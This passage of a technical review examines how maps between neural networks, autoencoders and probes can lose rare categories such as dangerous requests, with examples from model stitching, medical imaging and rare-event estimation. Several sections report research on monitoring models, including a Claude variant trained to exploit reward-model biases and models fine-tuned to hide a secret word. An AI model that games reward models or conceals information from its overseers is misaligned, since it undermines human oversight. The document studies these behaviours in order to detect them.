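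Chen and colleagues scaled each transferred vector back to length 1, so shrinkage could make a steering vector fail only by changing its direction. This happens when the map shrinks some of the vector's components more than others. Suppose the Czech vector consists of two components of equal size, one shared by all foreign languages and one specific to Czech. If the map keeps 98% of the shared component and 8% of the specific one, the rescaled vector is almost entirely the shared component. It would push the model away from English but hardly towards Czech. The published results cannot confirm this, because they include only the number of responses in the intended language, not the languages of the other responses.

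A direct test would add Czech text to the map's training data and check whether the vector then transfers. Chen and colleagues did not run this test. Languages that are rare in OpenWebText are probably also rare in the text that trained the models, so the smaller model may have learned a cruder representation of them, which no map could improve. Either this weakness in the model or a shortage of training data for the map would produce the correlation with frequency.

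### A failed steering vector may leave the information intact

Steering a model with a vector is a harder test than checking whether a probe can still detect the concept, because the vector has to change what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses directly for truthfulness and sentiment. They constructed a series of directions between two extremes. One was the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The other was adjusted for how much activations vary within each class, which makes it better at telling the classes apart. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

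In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the simple difference or closer to it than the best direction for probing was. After transfer between models, the steering vector kept a smaller share of its native effect than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

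The failure of the Czech steering vector in 2B also doesn't show whether a Czech probe from 9B would work there, because steering vectors and probes transfer through maps in opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues' probing experiments show that a transferred probe can fail even when the information it needs is still present. They transferred sparse autoencoders, and the probes built on them, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight classification tasks, but not on identifying programming languages or human languages. When the researchers retrained the probes on the same transferred latents, accuracy on these two tasks recovered, which shows that the latents still separated the categories and only the probes' weights were wrong.

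### Tokens the map never saw

A category can also be missing entirely from the map's training data. Chen and colleagues fitted another map between the chat versions of the two Gemma models and used it to transfer vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions, such as writing in capital letters. The results were weaker than for languages. No transferred vector did better than the native one, and transfer from the 2B model to the 9B model was generally poor.

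They conjecture that the cause was the chat template, the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation. The researchers computed these steering vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the activations depend heavily on the template. OpenWebText does not contain template tokens, so the map never learned to translate their activations. This explanation applies to the instruction vectors but not to the language vectors, which came from ordinary text.

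Fitting a map on conversations would test the conjecture, but Chen and colleagues left that for later work. They also note that some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so the vectors were probably noisy before any transfer.

### Grammar transfers more reliably than meaning

To study concepts other than languages, Chen and colleagues looked at the latents of sparse autoencoders transferred between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar and punctuation stayed the same but the meaning changed completely. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and as semantic if it was active on only some.

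They then measured how well each latent's contribution to predicting the next token in one model correlated with its contribution in the other. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The pattern was similar in all three model families.

Chen and colleagues suggest that structural latents are active more often, so their directions have more variance and a map trained to minimize squared error is more likely to preserve them. This agrees with the earlier calculations, but the experiment did not test it. A fair test would compare structural and semantic latents of equal frequency. They also suggest that the larger model may have developed more specific concepts that the smaller one lacks, which would leave the map nothing to match. The classification is also noisy, because a latent that responds only to the word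 "But" counts as structural.

### Concepts that matter for safety

Researchers already use maps between models for safety work. Chen and colleagues mention one example, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025). A newer example, *PRISM* (2026), concerns language models that can call software tools. It uses a linear map to transfer a direction for changing behaviour from one model to another, using only benign inputs to fit the map and choose its settings.

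Building the map without harmful requests saves the work of collecting them, but it also means they have a frequency of zero in the data used to fit the map. With $p = 0$, the formula above gives $m = m_{\text{com}}$, so the map translates harmful requests by whatever rule fits benign ones. As in the ridge example, this can preserve the distinction between harmful and benign requests if benign requests also vary along the direction that marks harm and both models represent that variation in the same way. Otherwise the map may lose the distinction.

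Probes sometimes transfer without any map. Tsatsos trained safety probes on base models and applied them unchanged to distilled successors, which are copies trained further on a stronger model's answers. The probes still worked, although the direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated. Tsatsos trained on seven groups of requests at a time and held out the eighth, which is useful because a rare danger may well be of a kind the probe has not seen. These results show how much two closely related models have in common, but they provide little evidence about maps between unrelated ones.

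Transferred probes often score very high. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred a probe for positive and negative sentiment from a small Pythia model to two larger ones, using a map learned from 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The transferred probe scored 98.5% and 98.9% as high as probes trained on the larger models themselves.

The score here is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on how common the positive class is, which makes it suitable for rare categories. But it is an average over the examples within each class. Suppose a probe for dangerous requests has an AUROC of 0.98, and one dangerous request in a hundred is of a special kind. If transfer leaves the probe no better than chance on that kind, the AUROC falls only to about 0.975, which is more than 99% of its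 original value. To rule out such a loss, researchers would have to report a separate score for each kind of dangerous request.

Sentiment is also an easy case, because any large sample of ordinary text will contain plenty of both classes.

### Maps from activations to text

Some newer maps turn activations into written descriptions. These matter increasingly for safety because a model's written reasoning may not include everything it computes. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases production monitors on such maps, but Lindsey's team does not consider the maps reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

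Natural language autoencoders reconstruct an activation from a written description of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them to minimize squared reconstruction error, averaged over a corpus that was about 95% general text. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. As with other maps, this figure does not show which concepts are in the missing 20–40%.

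The descriptions tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. When a text discussed the records of a Korean dynasty, a description might name a king or a book that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so training does favour accuracy to some extent. But false statements that fit the theme were also more useful for reconstruction than unrelated ones. Training can therefore partly reward a plausible wrong detail, which a reader cannot easily tell from a right one.

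These autoencoders can nevertheless describe a concept that never appears in their training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from documents about an invented Oxford study, none of which were in the autoencoder's training text. The autoencoder's descriptions still mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had latents for individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea.

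The likely reason is that the language autoencoder began as a copy of the model under study, so it already had the knowledge in its weights, whereas Chen and colleagues' affine maps had to learn every correspondence from web text. A concept's frequency in the map's training data may therefore matter less if the map starts from a model that knows the concept. The result also depended on the layer, as autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models.

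### When better reconstruction leaves out useful information

Longer training does not always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a passage was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction score kept rising.

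One possible explanation from Bazzani and Mossing, which they did not test directly, is that a description has limited room, so details that help reconstruction replace others that are more useful to an auditor. This resembles the competition for latents in a sparse autoencoder, although the competing details need not be rare. Whatever the cause, the decline shows that average reconstruction can improve while specific information is lost.

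A description may identify an activation almost uniquely but omit the distinction that matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a similar system. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A description of a request's topic and style could be enough to find it among a thousand others without mentioning that the request was dangerous.

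Removing what two models share can make a rare concept easier to detect. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used an autoencoder to describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

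Averaging over tokens has the opposite effect. Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so Bazzani and Mossing described the average activation over a window of tokens instead. A concept present at only one token in a window of 64 contributes a sixty-fourth of the average. Recovery of secret words, which were most visible at the start of the model's reply, fell steadily as the window widened. But when the model had invented information, signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. Training the autoencoder on averaged activations as well as single ones made it better at recovering secret words from wide windows.

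## How can a lost category be found if nobody labelled it?

Researchers can look for inputs on which a model does unusually badly, or on which two networks give different answers, and then work out what those inputs have in common. Either search can miss a rare category, and showing that a model handles a rare category well requires a large sample. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers of medical images, because doctors can later label categories that the original test left out. These experiments do not involve maps between networks, but several of the methods would work on such maps with small changes.

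### A collapsed lung with and without a drain

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained to recognize 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

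The patients without a drain are the ones in danger. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Since 80% of the pneumothorax pictures in the test set showed a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. (The figures do not fit together perfectly. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative pictures, an 80% share would give an overall AUROC of 0.91.)

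The label "pneumothorax" covered two groups on which the network performed very differently, which is an example of hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found it in a network that detects hip fractures. That network had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it caught only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but more than half of the dozen or so that the network missed.

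Rarity is only one possible cause of such failures. In MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the group with the worst results was the most common one. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and a network trained on the collection had an AUROC of 0.76 on it, compared with 0.91 overall. Metal implants and other hardware made up only 11%, but the network's AUROC on them was 0.98. Hardware is easy to see, while degenerative disease is subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. A check of only the rare groups in MURA would have missed the problem.

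### Fuller labels, error audits and clustering

The most direct method is to list the subgroups in advance and have an expert label them in the test data. The training data don't need these labels, which saves a lot of work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues obtained the hip and limb results this way. But the method cannot reveal a subgroup missing from the list, and new diseases or treatments can make the list outdated. In the example of the dangerous requests, a list of known dangers would not include a new kind of danger.

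Another method is to look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The method doesn't require a list of categories, but whoever looks has to recognize the pattern, and a very rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one.

The third method is to have an algorithm propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the network's last-layer activations for all the test pictures in a class into two to five clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. They then looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the pictures in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so an auditor could easily have spotted the difference. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease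 made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

The researchers considered only clusters of more than 100 pictures. A minimum size makes sense because error rates in tiny clusters are mostly noise. But if a category makes up one in a thousand examples of its class, the class would have to contain more than 100,000 examples before the category could qualify as its own cluster.

K-means also tends to miss rare categories because it minimizes the average squared distance from each point to its centre. Suppose a category with a frequency of one in a thousand lies a distance of 3 from the rest. Giving it its own centre reduces the average by only about 0.009, which is the variance along the rare direction in the earlier ridge example. If the common points also follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 along another direction, splitting them in half along that direction reduces the average by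 $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. K-means would therefore split the common category many times before it separated the rare one. A search for isolated points, or for small dense regions, does not have this bias.

### Newer ways to find weak groups

Researchers call the automatic search for such groups slice discovery and have tried many variations on clustering. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. GEORGE compresses a model's activations to two dimensions and clusters them within each class. Spotlight searches for dense regions where the loss is high. Domino uses a separate model that represents images and text together, so it can also suggest a description of each group.

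Several of these methods use both an input's content and the model's behaviour on it. *AIA²* (2026) explains that clustering by content alone ignores the model's behaviour, while clustering by predictions alone groups unrelated inputs. Its method therefore combines a text's embedding, taken from a separate model, with the classifier's predictions, and clusters texts using both.

Konforti and colleagues use classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base their answer on those concepts. Their method clusters the classifier's mistakes by the concepts involved, so each group comes with an explanation. Some groups are only noise, so the method also ranks them, favouring groups whose members are similar and receive the same wrong answer. The ranking penalizes very small groups, which helps against noise but could push a rare category far down the list.

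Hospital records often lack the details that would define the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CAPRA, which estimates details such as the patient's age band or the picture's quality from the image itself. The method uses a small set of images with complete records to calibrate these estimates, measure how closely each detail is tied to failure, and help choose the final model. On photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came from labelling 2–5% of the data.

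CAPRA's groups for the retinal photographs matched the recorded detail most closely tied to failure 83% of the time, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone. On chest X-rays, a rival method matched it 84% of the time and CAPRA 71%. The detail most closely tied to failure varied, from age in the retinal photographs to the location of the lesion in pictures of skin. CAPRA saves labelling, but someone still has to decide which details to estimate. It also leaves very small groups out of its worst-group figures.

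In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) do not specify any details in advance. They argue that clustering a network's own activations can hide the cause of a failure. Training encourages a network to ignore variations that do not affect the diagnosis, such as scanner noise, so these variations may be missing from the activations even when they cause errors.

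They therefore summarized each X-ray by how its energy is divided between coarse and fine detail, and clustered the summaries. In one test, they used a network to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays from a collection it had not trained on. Its AUROC was 0.835 overall and between 0.82 and 0.87 for every group defined by age, sex or camera position, but only 0.645 for the worst group found by clustering.

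That group combined pictures from clusters with fewer than ten pictures each. Performance on such groups was worse than average in seven of nine comparisons and better in two. Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by the appearance of the pictures or by patient data. The method can therefore show that a network is unreliable on certain pictures without identifying a category that a doctor would recognize.

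### Searching the source instead of the mapped representation

A map that merges two categories creates a more severe version of this problem. Suppose that a map $T$ sends the activations $h_1$ of a dangerous request and $h_2$ of an ordinary one to the same point. Any rule $c$ that assigns clusters on the basis of the mapped activations must then treat them alike:

$$T(h_1) = T(h_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c(T(h_1)) = c(T(h_2))$$

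More generally, if $D$ is the distinction between dangerous and ordinary requests, then

$$I(D;\, c(T(h))) \;\le\; I(D;\, T(h))$$

Clustering cannot add information about $D$ that the mapped activations lack, even with a better algorithm or more data. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as correct labels or the source's own activations.

The source's activations are usually easy to obtain, because the source has to compute them before the map can use them. They can also show what the map removed. One way to do this is to fit a second affine map back from the mapped activations to the originals, and to calculate what it fails to recover:

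$$r(x) = h(x) - \big(N\,T(h(x)) + c_0\big)$$

Here $N$ and $c_0$ are the matrix and offset of the reverse map. Suppose that dangerous requests differ from ordinary ones by 3 along one direction, and that the map removes this direction completely. The reverse map can do no better than output the overall average along that direction, so $r$ has length about 3 for dangerous requests and 0.003 for ordinary ones. If the map had lost nothing else, sorting the inputs by the length of $r$ would put every dangerous request at the top.

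In practice a map also discards a lot of harmless detail, so an auditor would still have to cluster the remainders and read examples from each cluster. Simple shrinkage may not appear in $r$, because the reverse map can undo it. If the map reduced the gap from 3 to 0.25 without adding noise, $r$ would show no loss, but the receiver might be unable to use such a small gap. To find that kind of failure, the auditor would have to look at what the receiver does.

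If the source representation has already merged the two categories, the search has to use the raw inputs or another model's representation of those inputs, as *AIA²* and Halimi and colleagues do for different reasons.

### Comparing two networks input by input

Another approach is to compare two networks on each input, which needs no labels. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, used this approach to study pruning, which makes a network smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and 30 without any, and recorded the label each set gave most often to each picture. If pruning changed this label, they called the picture a pruning-identified exemplar.

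Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but it changed the most common label on 2,193 of the 50,000 test pictures. Removing 90% lowered accuracy to 72.6% and changed it on 5,136. Accuracy fell by large amounts in some classes and rose by smaller amounts in others.

These pictures were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all pictures. To find out why, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 pictures, some of them exemplars and some not:

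| Property of the picture | Exemplars | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 44% | 9% |

Someone looking for a collapse would want to find the fine distinctions, but the list also contains bad labels and ambiguous pictures, so a person has to read it.

Many of the exemplars probably reflect chance. Storing the weights with half the usual number of digits barely changed average accuracy (76.65% instead of 76.68%) but changed the most common label on 2,019 pictures. Some pictures are so close to a boundary between classes that almost any change can alter their label. Comparing two sets of unpruned networks would show how many label changes to expect from chance alone.

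An auditor can adapt the same method to a stitched network. The auditor runs each input through the receiver on its own, and again through the source, the stitching layer and the receiver's later layers, then ranks the inputs by how much the receiver's output probabilities differ between the two runs. Training several stitching layers from different random starts, or on different samples, would show which differences are consistent. Stitching the receiver to itself would show how many differences arise from the stitching procedure alone.

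Suppose the two networks disagree on every dangerous request and on 2% of ordinary ones. Out of a million requests, they will disagree on about 20,980, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Dangerous requests then make up 4.8% of the disagreements, compared with 0.1% of all requests. Someone who read 62 randomly chosen disagreements would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous request. They would have to read 2,995 randomly chosen requests to have the same chance.

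Mai and colleagues' satellite photographs would be a good place to try this. Sorting the disagreements by category would show whether the stitched network's new errors fall mostly in a few categories.

This comparison can find only distinctions that affect the receiver's output. In the earlier example, where the receiver only identifies languages, the comparison would miss the collapse because every answer stays correct. Searching the source's activations does not have this limitation, so the two methods work well together.

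### Using a sparse autoencoder to suggest categories

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are well suited to organizing a long list of disagreements. An autoencoder produces many candidate concepts that nobody had to name, and researchers can then check which ones are related to an outcome of interest. In large evaluations, simpler methods did better than autoencoders at detecting concepts that researchers had named in advance. In one evaluation, classifiers trained on a model's original activations did at least as well as those trained on an autoencoder's latents across 113 tasks. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original.

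An error in this use is also easier to correct. If an autoencoder suggests that a model fails on questions about poisons, researchers can collect such questions and test the model on them. The result doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder's latent detected poisons reliably.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) applied this idea to comparing two language models. They represented each word in about 80 million words of text by its embedding from a separate model and the probabilities that the two compared models gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 latents on these representations, then kept the latents whose strongest examples showed a consistent difference between the two models. Another language model described the group of examples for each latent they kept.

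The number of differences found had little to do with the gap in average performance. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity per word (9.86 and 9.80), a measure based on average log loss. Yet comparing these two families produced more distinct groups than comparing models of different sizes or comparing models before and after further training. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, for example, and OLMo was better at some uses of HTML.

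To study a map, one could use the probabilities from the receiver alone and from the stitched network. The embeddings would come from a separate model, so a collapse in the map would not affect them.

A rare category could still be missing from the results, because an autoencoder with few latents tends to learn common features first, as the allocation model and the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest. Tjuatja and Neubig also ignored any latent active on fewer than ten words. Training the autoencoder only on inputs where the two networks disagree would make a lost category more common in its data. In the example above, dangerous requests would become 48 times as frequent. Even then, the absence of a latent for a category would not show that the map preserved it.

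### How many examples are enough?

Once someone has identified a group, they can measure its loss directly. Suppose they test a model on $n$ examples from the group and find no failures. If the true failure rate were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 1\%$, the chance falls below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If 299 examples show no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If only 20 examples are tested and none fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

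If the group makes up one in a thousand inputs, a random sample of 299,000 inputs will contain 299 from the group on average, with nearly an even chance of fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 299, the sample would need about 330,000 inputs. Someone also has to recognize which inputs belong to the group, which is impossible if nobody knows it exists.

Collecting examples from each group separately takes much less work. If a test includes 299 examples of every known group, the worst-group loss is based on the same number of examples whether the worst group is rare or common. The simple average over such a test does not describe ordinary use, but weighting each group's loss by its real frequency gives an average that does.

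### The danger of picking the worst of many groups

A search through many groups can also find a problem that does not exist. Suppose that a method divides the data into 100 groups of 20 examples, and that the model's true error rate is 5% in every group. The chance that any one group shows at least four errors, an observed rate of 20% or more, is 1.6%. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups does so is

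$$1 - (1 - 0.0159)^{100} \approx 0.80$$

There is an 80% chance that some group's observed error rate is at least four times its true rate. The largest observed error among many small groups therefore tends to be higher than the true worst-group error.

One solution is to require stronger evidence before flagging a group. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, each flagged result should have less than a 0.05% chance of occurring if nothing is wrong, which takes at least six errors out of 20. But a group with a true error rate of 20% would reach six errors only about one time in five, so this rule would usually miss it.

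It is better to test a suspicious group on new data than on the data used to find it. If the group's true error rate is an ordinary 5%, a new sample of 20 from it has only a 1.6% chance of containing four or more errors. A new sample of 100 would contain about five errors at that rate, or about 20 if the true rate is 20%. Testing on new data requires a description of the group, or a fixed rule for assigning new examples to it, which is another reason to prefer methods that provide one.

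The same caution applies to studies already described. Hooker and colleagues tested each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at the 5% level, so they should expect about 50 significant results by chance. They found 68 when they removed 30% of the weights, which is weak evidence of uneven damage, but 637 when they removed 90%. In a related experiment, Halimi and colleagues checked their clusters against random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and sick patients. The AUROC varied more across the clusters than across the random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much.

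### Sampling where failures are likely

When researchers can run only a limited number of tests, they can sample more heavily where they expect failures and then correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could vary. With random sampling, measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million samples.

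Failures turned out to be highly concentrated. In one problem, 82% of the failures of the language model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers' method finds such patterns in a first batch of tests and then chooses similar inputs more often. If $P(z)$ is the normal probability of an input $z$ and $Q(z)$ is the new one, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_n f_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

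where $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on the $i$th input and 0 otherwise. An input that the new method chooses ten times as often as normal counts a tenth as much. In the best case, this gave the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer model runs.

The estimate is unbiased only if every input that can cause a failure still has some chance of being selected. Kim and colleagues therefore mix in some samples from the original distribution. Their method also needs a few failures to learn from, and they left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare.

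A probe on the source's activations could also direct the search. Suppose it flags 1% of all requests, including 90% of the dangerous ones. Then 9% of flagged requests are dangerous, so finding the 299 dangerous requests needed would take about 3,300 flagged requests instead of 299,000 random ones. But if the stitched network handles all 299 correctly, the 1% limit on its failure rate applies only to dangerous requests that the probe flags. The network could still fail on all the others, so its total failure rate on dangerous requests could be as high as 10.9%. The map may also be most likely to lose the requests that the probe misses, if the probe and the map both depend on the same weakly represented direction.

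### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Similar methods can estimate how often a language model does something rare. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke failures, can find examples but does not measure their frequency. Their method works in stages. It first finds prompts that produce moderately extreme behaviour, then searches near them for more extreme behaviour. Multiplying the proportions that pass each stage gives the estimated frequency. If three stages each kept a tenth of the prompts, the estimate would be one in a thousand.

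They used the method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 tests. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. However, the prompts came from a mathematical procedure that selects words from another model's vocabulary, so the results do not show how often real users would see such behaviour. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the behaviour becomes more extreme, so a category that fails suddenly, with no partial failures nearby, would be much harder to find.

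*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. The method generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activations. It then copies answers from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting each answer's weight so that each group's total probability stays the same. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping, so if the activations did not distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, the method would be less efficient but still correct on average.

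An estimate that is correct on average can still be misleading in a single run. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Methods that search through possible inputs often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable when a missed danger would be catastrophic, and propose a scoring rule that lets researchers set how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

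Small tests can also support forecasts about much larger deployments. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt leads to a harmful answer, rather than just whether it did so once. They converted each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the most dangerous prompts, the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ rises roughly linearly with $\log n$. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger $n$. From tests of 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

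This approach could be applied to a stitched network by using the probability of a wrong answer to each input. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same kinds of prompts, and note that a small test may not capture the extremes. A category that makes up one in a thousand prompts has a 41% chance of being absent from a sample of 900. If the map has lost that category and the sample contains nothing similar, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them may badly underestimate the risk.

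## Where was the distinction lost, and can training restore it?

A stitched network may treat dangerous requests like ordinary ones because the source never encoded the distinction, the map dropped it, or the receiver doesn't use it. Each fault needs a different remedy. Retraining the map can help if the map dropped the distinction, but no map can restore one that the source never encoded. Comparing probes at different points usually shows where the distinction was lost, but this requires some labelled examples of the rare category. Most of the evidence on these faults and remedies comes from classifiers and sparse autoencoders, not from maps between networks.

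### Comparing three probes

Someone who has labelled some dangerous requests can train the same kind of linear probe separately on the source's activations, the mapped activations, and the activations the receiver produces when it processes the same requests on its own.

The probe's training data should contain equal numbers of dangerous and ordinary requests. Otherwise the probe could reach 99.9% accuracy by calling every request ordinary. The test data should also be balanced, and they must be new, because with 4,096 numbers per request, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 requests it is trained on, even if their labels are random. With 200 new requests of each kind, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between the three probes could be due to chance.

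| Source's activations | Mapped activations | Receiver's own activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Either | The source does not encode the distinction at this layer |
| High | Near chance | Either | The map dropped it |
| High | High | Near chance | The receiver does not normally represent it here, so its later layers probably ignore it |
| High | High | High | The information arrived, but the receiver may not be able to use it in this form |

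For an affine map, there is a simple check on these results. A probe with weights $w$ on the mapped activations gives the score

$$w^\top(Mh + b) = (M^\top w)^\top h + w^\top b$$

which is also the score of a linear probe on the source, with weights $M^\top w$. The best linear probe on the mapped activations therefore cannot beat the best one on the source. If it seems to, the probes probably had too few examples or too strong a penalty on their weights.

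The last row of the table needs a further test, in which an auditor applies the probe trained on the receiver's own activations to the mapped ones without retraining it. If this probe fails where a retrained one succeeds, the map has kept the distinction but moved it to a direction that the receiver's later layers may not respond to. Chen and colleagues' probes for programming languages failed in this way. To test whether the receiver uses the distinction, the auditor can also shift the mapped activations along the probe's direction and check whether the receiver's answers change. A probe alone cannot show this, because its weights are trained separately and it can detect information that the network never uses.

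When a linear probe fails to find the distinction, the distinction may still be present in a form that a flat boundary can't separate, or at a different layer or token.

### Exact and near mergers

Once two requests have exactly the same representation, every later calculation gives the same result for both, so the only way to recover the distinction is to go back to something that still separates them, such as the source's activations.

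A near merger is different, because what matters to a probe is the gap between two categories relative to the spread within each. Suppose that both categories follow bell curves with standard deviation $s$, and that their centres are a distance $d$ apart. On balanced data, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a gap of 3 and a spread of 1, this is 93%. If a map shrinks everything along this direction to a twelfth of its size, the gap falls to 0.25, but the spread falls to 0.083 and the best accuracy is still 93%. If the map also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best accuracy falls to 55%. Probes should therefore rescale the activations before training, so that a penalty on large weights does not hide a small but clean gap. The receiver's frozen layers cannot rescale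 them.

Categories that appear to have merged can still be readable. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) paired up the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five combined labels until its representations formed five tight clusters, as the theory of neural collapse predicts. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. The researchers identified these smaller clusters automatically and used them as labels to train a linear classifier. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

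Yang and colleagues found this fine structure in two families of network, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG. Similar categories were also harder to separate. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the representations of crabs and lobsters were mixed together, and so were those of bicycles and motorcycles. Dangerous requests that closely resemble ordinary ones may also be hard to separate from them. The experiments used equally common classes, so they do not show how well rare ones survive.

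A map trained on squared error may lose fine structure even when the source contains it, because the differences within each cluster are small.

### Harmful intent before and after reconstruction

The closest published test of whether a map loses a distinction comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes on the model's layer 20 activations with probes on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations. These correspond to the first two probes in the procedure above, with the autoencoder as the map.

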